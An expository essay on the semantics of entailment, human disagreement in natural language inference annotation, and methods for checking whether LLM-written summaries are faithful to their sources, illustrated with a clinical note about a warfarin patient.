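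Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore resist the conclusion in *Insensitive Semantics* (2005). They think that only a short list of expressions, including "I", "here", "now" and "that", changes its contribution with the context, and that almost every other sentence keeps a minimal content. On their view, Pia's words express the proposition that the leaves are green both times, and only the other things she conveys differ. One of their tests is to report speech from a new context. Someone who heard both conversations can say "Pia said twice that the leaves are green". But if Jones says "I am hungry", Smith can't report this as "Jones said that I am hungry". They also argue that people in different situations could hardly understand or repeat one another if nearly every word's contribution varied with context.

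Their critics ask whether the minimal content is true of painted leaves. Cappelen and Lepore answer that this is a question for other inquiries, because a theory of meaning only has to specify that the sentence is true if the leaves are green, not what it takes for something to be green. That may be reasonable for a theory of language, but it is less helpful to someone checking a text. If painted leaves count as green, a checker of minimal content will approve the sentence that misled the botanist. If they don't, it will reject Pia's first remark, which misled nobody.

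The same difficulty can arise in Ms A's clinic. Suppose a nurse takes her blood on Friday, but the laboratory spoils the sample and gets no result. "Ms A was retested on Friday" is good enough for a receptionist who wants to know whether she came, but a doctor waiting for the new INR would call it false. Cappelen and Lepore may be right that both readers grasp the same minimal content, and checking that content is worthwhile because it would catch a summary that named the wrong patient or day. But the doctor needs to know whether there is a new reading, and certifying the minimal content wouldn't guarantee that there is.

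### English as a formal language

Montague was far more optimistic about exactness. He saw "no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians" and thought one mathematical theory could cover both. He supported this by writing exact rules for deliberately small fragments of English.

His method pairs each rule of grammar with a rule for meaning, so that the meaning of a sentence can be calculated from the meanings of its words and the way they are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) gives a simple case. Let "walks" stand for the set of things that walk and "sings" for the set of things that sing. The rule for "and" takes the overlap of the two sets:

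*"John walks and sings" is true if and only if John is in Walk ∩ Sing.*

Anything in the overlap between the set of things that walk and the set of things that sing is in both sets, so "John walks and sings" entails "John walks". Entailment has an exact definition here. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every admissible model in which the first is true, where a model is a mathematical structure that assigns a meaning to each word.

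The method also works for less obvious cases. Montague (1973), in *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English*, analyzes a fragment of English that he keeps as simple as he can while covering the most puzzling examples he knows of. "John finds a unicorn" and "John seeks a unicorn" have the same grammar, but only the first guarantees that there is a unicorn. In Montague's analysis, "seek" relates John to something more abstract than an individual animal, so John can seek a unicorn without seeking a particular one. Montague also derives "every man loves a woman" in two ways, one in which the men may love different women and one in which they all love the same woman. A checker built like this could reject a clinical summary that changed "the doctor looked for a clot" to "the doctor found a clot".

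It could do so only if someone had specified how the two verbs differ. Montague first treats "find" in the same general way as "seek", then adds a rule, called a meaning postulate, that excludes models in which a person finds something that doesn't exist. In his 1970 fragment, which lacks such rules, "every alleged murderer is a murderer" is rightly not valid, since an allegation may be false. But "every tall murderer is a murderer" isn't valid either, because the general treatment of adjectives doesn't distinguish "tall" from "alleged". Montague notes that further rules for particular adjectives can fix this.

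The theory takes the meanings of individual words as given, and each model assigns them. One model may put the cut-off for "slightly high" at 3.5 and another at 4.0, and nothing in the theory favors either. "Ms A's INR is slightly high and rising" entails "Ms A's INR is slightly high" in both models, so a checker can approve the inference without knowing the cut-off. The checker does have to assume that the cut-off is the same in both sentences, which may not hold if the first comes from a specialist's note and the second from an LLM's summary. And it needs a cut-off to infer "her INR was slightly high" from "her INR was 3.8".

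Montague's theory also takes context as given. In it, meanings are functions of a possible world and a context of use, and the context can include any relevant features. The theory can therefore represent Pia's two remarks by letting "green" apply to the leaves in one context and not in the other. But it doesn't explain how to tell which features of a conversation are relevant, which is the point Travis presses.

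Stokhof (2017) observes that this approach assumes formal languages resemble natural ones closely enough to model them. The assumption has worked well for words such as "and", "every" and "no", which contribute largely to the structure of a sentence's meaning. It has not produced a complete formal account of English, and semanticists now mostly study particular constructions instead of writing out whole fragments as Montague did. LLMs can draft logical translations of sentences well beyond his fragments, but if a translation turns "was retested" into the predicate Retested(x), someone must still decide whether a spoiled sample counts as retested.

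## When does one text follow from another, and why do people disagree?

Strictly, a text entails only what must be true if the text is true. Ms A's note therefore doesn't entail that she skipped a dose of warfarin, though many readers would conclude that she did. Researchers who build programs to recognize what follows from a text have mostly tried to match those readers' judgments.

The usual task for testing whether one text follows from another is natural language inference (NLI). A person or program reads a premise and a hypothesis, then labels the pair as entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction (it conflicts with the premise) or neutral (neither). Some automatic scores for summaries rely on NLI models, so the definitions of these labels affect which summaries pass.

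### Certainly true, or probably true?

The PASCAL challenge on textual entailment, an early competition in this field, defined entailment more loosely than logicians do. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) reports that a premise entailed a hypothesis if someone who read the premise would typically conclude that the hypothesis was "most likely true". The reader could use common background knowledge. The organizers, Ido Dagan and colleagues, called the definition "clearly not mature yet" and expected to refine it.

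Under strict entailment, where the conclusion must be true, adding sentences to the note can never undo an inference. If the conclusion only has to be most likely true, "she skipped a dose" may follow from the first paragraph and stop following once we read in the next paragraph that she took it after all. Every sentence in a summary can also pass this looser test while the summary as a whole probably contains a mistake. If each of ten sentences has a 90% chance of being true, and the chances are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

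### What kind of inference is "she skipped a dose"?

In *Local Textual Inference* (2005), Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch objected that the competition mixed different kinds of inference. They identified three kinds that depend on language and a less clearly defined category of world knowledge.

| Kind | Text | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Bill murdered John. | Bill killed John. |
| Conventional implicature, or presupposition | Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right. | Bush was right. |
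| Conversational implicature | I had the time to read your paper. | I read your paper. |
| World knowledge | He arrived in Baghdad. | He arrived in Iraq. |

Entailments follow from what the author asserts, but even these are easy to get wrong by matching words. "Ames was a clever spy" entails "Ames was a spy", so deleting "clever" is safe. But "Ames wasn't a clever spy" doesn't entail "Ames wasn't a spy". Similarly, a program that shortened "Ms A doesn't take aspirin daily" to "Ms A doesn't take aspirin" would introduce an error.

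A conventional implicature is something the author is committed to without asserting it as the main point. It can survive negation. For example, "Kerry realized that Bush was right" and "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" both commit the author to Bush being right. A conversational implicature depends on the assumption that a cooperative author says as much as she knows, and she can cancel it without contradicting herself. "I had the time to read your paper" suggests that she read it, but she can add "but I decided to go play tennis instead."

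"She was told to skip one dose, but she took it anyway" is also consistent, so being told to skip a dose doesn't entail "she skipped one dose". Nor does "told" commit the writer to that conclusion, as "realize" would. The inference looks more like the example about reading a paper. But a clinician who writes the note straight after giving the instruction can't yet know what Ms A will do, so the clinician's silence about it suggests nothing. The inference then depends on the general knowledge that patients usually follow such instructions.

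Zaenen and colleagues accept that a test of language can't exclude all world knowledge. They would allow common, unchanging facts, such as that Baghdad is in Iraq, and want the limits stated explicitly. What one patient did after an appointment isn't really that kind of fact, so a checker built on their principles should reject the sentence. They also found that the competition's own labels were inconsistent about such knowledge. One label depended on knowing that BSE is a disease, although the letters have many other meanings, while another was apparently right only if readers didn't know that "Teen Spirit" is short for the title of a Nirvana song.

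Christopher Manning replied in the title of a 2006 paper that textual inference is hard to circumscribe, "but you know it when you see it". According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, he argued that the task should feel natural to untrained people and that programs should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. The abstract of his talk *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006) likewise describes the aim as drawing conclusions "as a human would", using whatever common sense that requires. On his approach, the inference that Ms A skipped the dose is good if most readers would make it, whichever category it belongs to.

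That is a sensible goal for a program that searches documents, where a plausible match is useful. It is riskier for a doctor adjusting a dose, who particularly needs to know about patients who didn't follow instructions. Researchers never formally settled the dispute, but the large datasets that followed relied more on natural judgments than on detailed rules. Those datasets work best if people tend to make the same judgments.

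### How much do people disagree?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by taking 100 pairs of sentences from each of five datasets and showing each pair to 50 people. The raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true", using the middle when the premise left the hypothesis open. After the researchers removed unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

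If disagreement were just noise, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve around the right answer. To test this, the researchers fitted a single curve and a mixture that could include several curves to some of the ratings, then compared how well each predicted ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had one cluster of ratings, but 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. The mixtures generally predicted the held-back ratings at least as well as the single curve. On one pair, for example, people disagreed about whether swatting has to be forceful.

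Raters disagreed more when they had more context. In a further experiment, which they call exploratory, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people single words, whole sentences or a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs, though some of the increase may have come from the effort of reading longer texts. The results don't support the idea that showing annotators the rest of Ms A's note would make them agree.

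In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) present ChaosNLI, a dataset that includes 100 new human labels for each of 3,113 pairs from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI. They chose pairs for which only three of the original five annotators had chosen the most common label, so the results exaggerate how much people disagree about ordinary pairs.

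The most popular label changed for 25% of the selected SNLI items and 32% of the selected MNLI items, or about 4% and 5% of the full sets. In one item, the premise describes a woman wearing headphones on a bench, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the first five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the next 100 chose neutral. Collecting more votes corrected that label, but on many other items a large minority still disagreed with the majority.

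### An item with 25, 49 and 26 votes

One ChaosNLI item has the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". Of 100 annotators, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction.

Entropy measures how evenly the votes are spread. With pᵢ for the share of votes that label i received, the calculation is:

*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = 0.25 × 2.00 + 0.49 × 1.03 + 0.26 × 1.94 ≈ 1.51 bits.*

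Entropy would be 0 if everyone agreed and log₂ 3, or about 1.58, if the votes were split equally. This item is therefore close to the maximum. The chance that two annotators agree is easier to interpret. If we draw them at random from a large population with the same vote shares, it is:

*0.25² + 0.49² + 0.26² ≈ 0.37.*

They would agree 37% of the time, hardly more than the 33% expected if everyone picked a label at random.

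Strictly, the answer is neutral, because the premise would be true whether every office were helpful or a few were terrible. Nie and colleagues didn't ask for explanations, but reasons for the other votes are easy to imagine. "Can be" may suggest "but aren't always", which supports entailment. Someone who reads the premise as general praise for tourist offices may think the hypothesis contradicts it.

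### Are the minority votes just mistakes?

Carelessness can't explain all of this disagreement. Nie and colleagues gave annotators a qualifying test and some training, then mixed in easy items on which earlier annotators had almost all agreed, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of these right. But a careful person can still misread a sentence, and vote counts alone can't distinguish a misreading from a legitimate minority view.

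In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate annotation errors from real disagreement by asking annotators to reconsider their labels. Four annotators labeled 500 ChaosNLI items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, giving 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still thought their own explanation made sense.

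In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but later rejected it. The two who chose neutral pointed out that the premise gives no maximum price, and they stood by this.

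Annotators withdrew 129 of the 878 distinct labels, or about 15%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Even then, items averaged 1.28 labels, so some still had more than one acceptable label.

This definition of error depends on people recognizing their own mistakes. The fourth annotator on the newspaper item chose contradiction and later withdrew it, although two of the other annotators thought the explanation for it made sense. The procedure counts that label as an error, but it could also be a defensible reading that the annotator gave up too easily.

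### Where the disagreement comes from

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) examined 450 ChaosNLI items, plus 60 MNLI items with no majority label. It sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories, and an item can belong to more than one.

| Where it arises | Category | What readers may disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the sentences | Lexical | Whether 40,000 people in a stadium is "many" |
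| | Implicature | Whether "some" means "not all" |
| | Presupposition | Whether "What changed?" implies that something did |
| | Probabilistic enrichment | Whether a man who nods agrees with the speaker |
| | Imperfection | What a fragment or a sentence with typos means |
| Gaps in the guidelines | Coreference | Whether both texts are about the same person or event |
| | Temporal reference | Which time the hypothesis is about |
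| | Interrogative hypothesis | What it would mean for a question to follow |
| Annotators' habits | Accommodating minimally added content | Whether a small addition matters |
| | High overlap | Whether similar wording is enough |

The most common source of disagreement was probabilistic enrichment, which means adding something likely but not certain. Inferring "skipped" from "was told to skip" would be an example. Of the 389 items for which the researchers identified a source of disagreement in the first round, 29% involved only probabilistic enrichment and 17% involved only lexical meaning, which includes vagueness.

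These were the researchers' guesses about other people's reasoning. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) checked them in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* by asking annotators to explain their own choices. Their dataset, LiveNLI, has 122 items, each labeled by at least ten annotators, who could choose more than one label. The explanations largely fitted the ten categories, though some new reasons appeared.

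People chose only one label in 83% of responses, and 53% of all responses were entailment or contradiction. Much of the variation therefore came from people having clear but different views, rather than from everyone being unsure.

The researchers had included 12 items with unanimous original labels to catch inattentive annotators. Those labels again received the most votes, but some annotators gave reasonable arguments for other labels. In one item, the premise is that some wax models are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. Neutral received 73% of the weighted votes and entailment 23%. One annotator argued for entailment on the grounds that museums generally attract many visitors. LiveNLI's instructions may have encouraged such answers, since its annotators judged whether the statement was "most likely to be true", while ChaosNLI's judged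 whether it was "definitely correct".

Annotators' individual habits also contribute to disagreement. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the four VariErr annotators chose neutral for between 44% and nearly 60% of their labels. They also found cases where two people gave the same kind of reason but chose different labels. For example, both might point out that the premise doesn't mention something, but one chooses neutral and the other contradiction.

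Words such as "not", "every" and "most" seem to explain little of the variation, although formal semantics has its most successful rules for them. They can reverse which inferences are valid, as "wasn't" did with the clever spy, and having to keep track of such reversals might be expected to make people disagree more. In *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, Choi (2026) used a program to tag negation, quantifiers and related structure in all 3,113 ChaosNLI items from SNLI and MNLI.

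Formal structure explained only 3% to 5% of the variation in entropy across items, depending on the measure. The tourist office item, which had a nearly even split, contains none of the words that the program treats as reversing or blocking such inferences. The share could be different in ordinary text, because Choi's tagger is simple and ignores conditionals, and ChaosNLI leaves out most of the items on which people agree. But the result suggests that a checker with perfect rules for "not" and "every" would leave most of these disagreements unresolved.

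### What should a checker do with the disagreement?

The simplest option is to treat the most popular label as correct. A checker can then give a definite verdict, and developers can measure how often the checker is right. This works well when nearly everyone agrees. In the tourist office example, though, a label with only 49 of 100 votes counts as correct, and the other 51 votes are discarded.

A label that most annotators choose can also be wrong by the strict definition. In one example that Jiang and de Marneffe discuss, the premise is that 58% of a hospital company's beds are empty. The hypothesis repeats this and adds "said the report", although the premise mentions no report. Annotators were told to choose entailment only if the statement was "definitely correct", yet 97 of 100 chose it. A checker that copied them would approve an invented source, and there would be too little disagreement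 among the annotators to flag the error.

Nie and colleagues, like Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, would rather have models predict the whole distribution of labels. A clinic could then, for example, accept a sentence only if at least 95% of readers would say it follows, and send the rest to a clinician. This preserves the minority view, but someone has to choose the threshold based on how much harm a false sentence could do. The share of readers who say a sentence follows is also not the probability that it is true. If 70% of readers think Ms A skipped her dose, it doesn't follow that 70% of patients in her position skip theirs.

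Jiang and de Marneffe point out that the same distribution of votes can arise in two ways. Readers may understand the sentence the same way but be uncertain about the facts, or they may be certain but understand it differently. The clinic can't tell from vote shares which problem it has. The first requires more information about Ms A, while rewording the summary could fix the second.

Nobody has 100 votes on a newly written summary, so a model has to predict them. The models that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 predicted human votes poorly. By the researchers' main measure, giving each label a third of the votes on the MNLI items came closer to the human distribution than any of the models did. Those models are much weaker than current LLMs, but the researchers also found that a model's accuracy on the majority label did not indicate how well it predicted the distribution. A high score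 on an ordinary NLI test is therefore not enough to show that a checker can predict when readers will disagree.

The remaining option is to write stricter guidelines. A clinic could rule that an instruction never supports the claim that the patient followed it, that both texts are about the same patient, and that "today" means the date of the note. Annotators would have less to decide, and a checker could apply some of these rules mechanically. But the summary would have to say "she was told to skip one dose" instead of "she skipped one dose", and the clinic would have to reject "she will be retested on Friday" even though it sounds natural.

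Jiang and de Marneffe's counts give a rough idea of how much this could achieve. Gaps in the guidelines were the only source of disagreement in about 18% of the 389 items. A rule against merely probable inferences would also cover the 29% that involved only probabilistic enrichment, if annotators followed it consistently. ChaosNLI's annotators had a similar instruction and still disagreed, so a general warning probably needs specific rules and examples as well. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski object that strict rules make the task less natural, and a checker trained on the results would no longer predict what ordinary readers infer. That may be acceptable in a clinic, but annotators would still have to decide whether 3.8 is "slightly high".

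## Can a summary be checked against its source?

The usual partial specification for summaries is the entailment condition that Ms A's summary failed. A summary S is faithful to its source D if D entails every sentence s in S (D ⊨ s), so one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If each sentence scores 1 when the source entails it and 0 otherwise, the summary's score is its lowest sentence score.

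Faithfulness to a source differs from factuality, which is truth about the world. "Warfarin slows blood clotting" is true, but Ms A's note doesn't say so, so adding it would make a summary of the note less faithful but no less factual. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) call such additions accurate but inconsistent and count them as errors, partly because the summarizers of the time were usually wrong when they added something.

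### Comparing sentences in pairs

NLI models estimate whether one text entails another, so in principle they suit this task, but they learned mostly from pairs of single sentences and do badly when the premise is a whole article. In one example from Laban and colleagues, an NLI model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence.

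SummaC, their method, breaks the problem into sentence pairs:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Use an NLI model to estimate the probability that each source sentence entails each summary sentence.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability.
4. Average these.

For the same example, the probabilities were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
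|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The bottom row averages 0.67, and deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the average to 0.985. The table makes the error easy to find, but averaging the scores in step 4 departs from the definition, which would give the whole summary the lowest score in the row, 0.04.

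Step 3 also has a weakness, because it checks for support in one source sentence at a time. "Ms A has had nosebleeds and an INR above range" follows from her note, but only when two of its sentences are combined.

Laban and colleagues also trained a version that uses all the probabilities in a column instead of only the highest. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, the best result at the time, compared with 72.1% for the simple version. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful ones that it rejects, so guessing gets 50%.

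### Asking questions about the summary

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) describes another family of checks, which use questions to compare a summary with its source. Software picks out key phrases in the summary and writes a question about each. A question-answering model then answers from the source, and the software checks whether the answers fit the summary.

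Suppose a summary says Ms A's INR was high on Friday. The answer to "When was Ms A's INR 3.8?" is "Tuesday" according to the note but "Friday" according to the summary. Comparing the answers reveals the error, which the check that matched weekdays missed.

The method is less reliable when the question contains the mistake. The software might generate the question "How many doses did Ms A skip?" from "She skipped one warfarin dose". A model reading the note would probably answer "one", which matches the summary, even though the note only records an instruction. These checks were also slower and less accurate than SummaC. QuestEval, the best one that Laban and colleagues tested, had a balanced accuracy of 69.4% and processed about 23 documents a minute, while SummaC processed more than 400.

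### Splitting sentences into claims

A sentence can be partly right, and a single score for it doesn't show which part is wrong. *FActScore* (2023) therefore introduced a measure that splits a text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks them separately:

*score = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the text.*

An LLM splits the text into short statements. Another LLM, or a small model trained for checking such as MiniCheck, then decides whether the source document supports each one. The formula is still used, for instance in *HalluScan* (2026), where an LLM judge does both the splitting and the checking. The formula ignores omissions, so making fewer claims can raise a text's score.

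*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. The first two don't hold for Ms A's summary, because clinicians can dispute whether the source supports "slightly high", and a mistake about whether she skipped a dose matters more than a mistake about the day of the reading.

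There is also no agreed way to split a sentence. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact about one individual or a relationship between individuals. It should also make sense without its context. That still leaves several ways to split most sentences. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use the example "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was a mathematician and philosopher, but he was English and not a food critic. Three of their splits would then score as follows:

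| Claims about Babbage | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| He was a French mathematician; he was a philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| He was a mathematician; he was a philosopher; he was a food critic; he was French | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| He was a mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The four-way split is best because the two-way split mixes true and false information and the single claim leaves out most of the sentence. But an automatic splitter can produce any of the three.

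Wanner and colleagues measured the effect on biographies that 12 language models each wrote of 500 people, changing only the splitting method. The average score ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, and the score for GPT-4's biographies from 35.6% to 56.1%. Most of this spread came from one method, which relied on a grammatical parser and produced odd claims such as "Rights are civil". It was also the only method to rank ChatGPT above GPT-4. The methods that simply prompted an LLM gave averages between 33.0% and 35.3%, so a sensible choice of splitter limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

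One can also check how a sentence was split into claims. Wanner and colleagues ask an LLM whether the original sentence supports each claim, and recommend discarding claims that fail. *DecMetrics* (2025) uses an NLI model to test the reverse, whether the claims together support the original. Both tests are useful, but rely on the same kind of entailment judgment that splitting was supposed to make easier.

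A claim can also lose its meaning when separated from its sentence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which the splitter had to preserve every name, number, date and qualifier. The checker then rechecked each claim alongside the full original. The original passed only if all its claims did, which is closer to the definition of faithfulness than averaging the claims' scores.

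### What may a summary add from outside the source?

All these methods need a rule about when a summary can rely on outside knowledge. For example, a sentence about Ms A's raised risk of bleeding has no direct support in her note, but it follows from her INR and a basic fact about warfarin.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give such sentences their own label in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. They define D as the source and E as knowledge of the world outside it. E excludes knowledge of the language, since nobody could read the source without it.

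| Label | Definition | Example for Ms A's note |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | D ⊨ s | "Ms A takes warfarin." |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ not s | "Her INR was in range on Tuesday." |
| Out-dependent | D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do | "Her INR puts her at a raised risk of bleeding." |
| Fabricated | D does not entail s or not s, and D and E together do not entail s | "Ms A skipped one warfarin dose." |
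| Ambiguous | s has different labels on different readings | "She was told to have a retest on Friday." |

The last example is ambiguous because "on Friday" could be the day of the retest, which the note supports, or the day someone told her about it, which the note doesn't.

Calling the skipped dose "fabricated" is harsh, because the definition covers both reasonable guesses and inventions. A clinic that wanted to treat them differently would need a separate label for probable inferences.

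Ding and colleagues used these definitions to build VeriGray, a set of 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. One summary says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times. Its source, a news report, says that he became the youngest wearer of a green jacket in 1963 and received his sixth in 1986. Golf fans may think that the report also says he won six Masters, because they know that the winner receives a green jacket. Other readers have to look that up, so the summary's sentence is out-dependent.

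On average, about 15% of sentences were contradicting or fabricated, about 9% were out-dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. The contradicting or fabricated share differed widely between models. It was 32% for the small model Qwen3-8B and about 6% for GPT-5. Another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were out-dependent or ambiguous. A reader who accepts those would reject about 6% of its sentences, while a reader who wants only what the source supports would reject about 22%. The rule about outside knowledge therefore affects GPT-5's result more than its errors do.

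Nobody has written down E, so the definitions are less exact than they look. In practice, two graduate students searched the web and had to cite a reliable page for each out-dependent sentence. Others can therefore inspect their decisions, though different annotators might trust different pages. The definitions also assume that D and E never conflict. If a note mistakenly said that warfarin speeds up clotting, D would contradict E, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence.

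VeriGray takes its source texts from FaithBench, a benchmark that Forrest Bao and colleagues published earlier in 2025. FaithBench has two labels for difficult cases. An addition is "benign" if the source doesn't support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, so a reader finds it acceptable or welcome. A case is "questionable" if the classification may depend on whom you ask.

Ding and colleagues object that annotators can't apply these labels consistently. For example, one source mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary calls it the 2014 prize. FaithBench's annotators all marked this as consistent with the source, although working out the year requires knowing when the prize began. "Benign" also combines two judgments, whether outside knowledge supports the addition and whether the reader wants it. "Out-dependent" covers only the first, so each clinic can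 decide what its summaries may add.

"Ambiguous" is likewise narrower than "questionable", because annotators must be able to say what the different readings are. It is less clear how they should label "slightly high". They could treat every possible cut-off as a separate reading, but the data has so few ambiguous labels that they can't have done this often.

### How well do current checkers perform?

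The best checkers are now general LLMs that receive the source, the summary and a definition of what to look for. On VeriGray, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 83.6% with access to relevant web pages and 82.5% without them. With the pages, it caught 72% of the unfaithful sentences, and 75% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version had a balanced accuracy of 60.8% and caught only about a quarter of the unfaithful sentences.

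These conditions favored GPT-5. The web pages were the ones the annotators had saved while labeling, and GPT-5 was one of five LLMs that had flagged possible labeling mistakes for the annotators to review. The balanced accuracies also exclude the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences. When Ding and colleagues included these sentences, all the LLMs missed most of them, often marking out-dependent sentences as supported.

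A clinic could get more reliable results by trusting the checker only in easy cases. Ding and colleagues divide supported sentences into explicit ones, where everything has an equivalent in the source, and implicit ones, which require some inference. Of the sentences that GPT-5 with web pages called explicitly supported, less than 4% were unfaithful. These made up more than 60% of all sentences, and a person would check the rest.

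*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested two cheaper models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on two older collections of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C. Both models' answers matched the human labels for 86% to 89% of summaries. This is less impressive on SummEval, where only 18.4% of summaries are labelled "unfaithful" and a program that approved everything would score 81.6%. On QAGS-C, the labels are almost evenly split, and the same program would score about 48%.

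Two of the researchers then reviewed up to 100 summaries per collection where the models and the label did not all agree. Where both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. Some of the models' apparent mistakes were therefore probably labeling errors. But the reviewers saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them. When the reviewers disagreed with each other, a vote that counted each model's answer decided the final label.

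GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all date from 2025, and newer models may do better. The tests also used fairly short sources. Articles in SummEval and QAGS-C average fewer than 400 words.

### Long documents

When a source is many thousands of words long, a checker often works from excerpts. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six automatic checkers, including SummaC and MiniCheck, on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. For each summary sentence, the study's software retrieved the most similar source sentences and some surrounding text. It kept the checker's highest score for any excerpt, then averaged these scores over the summary.

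The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each summary in seven ways that should preserve its faithfulness, such as using synonyms, shortening it or restating a claim as an equivalent negative. A good checker should give the new version about the same score, but none did consistently. MiniCheck was among the steadiest, but its scores changed when statements became negative, especially for court judgments. This would be a problem in a clinic, where "her INR was above range" and "her INR was not at or below the top of her range" should get the same verdict.

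Scores also depended on how much surrounding text each excerpt included. When the excerpts from court judgments grew from one sentence to five, the average score from a checker called AlignScore rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's rose from 0.47 to 0.60, although the summaries were the same. For the stories and judgments, general claims that resembled many parts of the source also tended to score lower. Evidence for these claims is often scattered, so no single excerpt contains all of it.

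Without human labels for these summaries, Mujahid and colleagues could show that the scores were unstable, but not which scores were right. A lower score for a general claim might be correct if such claims are wrong more often. Their test didn't include the strongest LLM judges, some of which can read a whole court judgment at once.

### Do people apply the definition?

All the accuracy figures above measure a checker against human labels. Annotators who label a whole summary should call it unfaithful if even one sentence lacks support. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether they do.

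Five LLM judges scored every sentence in four benchmarks, and the scores were then combined by taking either the lowest or the average. If annotators followed the definition and the judges were perfect, the lowest score would always match the human label, while the average would match it only roughly. If the average fits the labels at least as well as the lowest score does, the annotators were probably following some other rule.

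Judges make mistakes, which complicates this. One false alarm in a ten-sentence summary cuts the lowest score from 1 to 0 but the average only to 0.9, so the average could fit better merely because it is less sensitive to mistakes. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often a judge could be wrong before this undermined the test. They then labeled 492 sentences themselves and found that every judge's error rate, between about 10% and 29%, was below the limit.

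The average fitted the human labels better for all five judges on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the others. The researchers then reviewed up to 25 summaries per benchmark that people had labeled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence.

| Benchmark | Judges whose average fits better | Share of human-approved summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed unfaithful |
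|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The review leaves little doubt that approved summaries contain real errors. It is weaker evidence of how common they are, because it covered only the most suspicious summaries and the numbers are small. The researchers also did the reviewing themselves. Their screen hid the judges' verdicts, but they were asked to label only flagged sentences, so they could have guessed the verdicts. The 40% for AggreFact-Other should be treated with particular caution, since more than half of the sentences in a random sample from that dataset were fragments or otherwise unclear.

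The annotators also may not have been averaging. An annotator who knows the rule but overlooks one bad sentence in a long summary would give the same label as one who notices the sentence and forgives it. Clearer instructions would help only the second annotator. The researchers' calculation also assumes that a judge's errors are random. If the judges consistently rejected out-dependent sentences that people accept, the lowest score would fit the labels badly even if people were applying the definition with a more generous view of outside knowledge.

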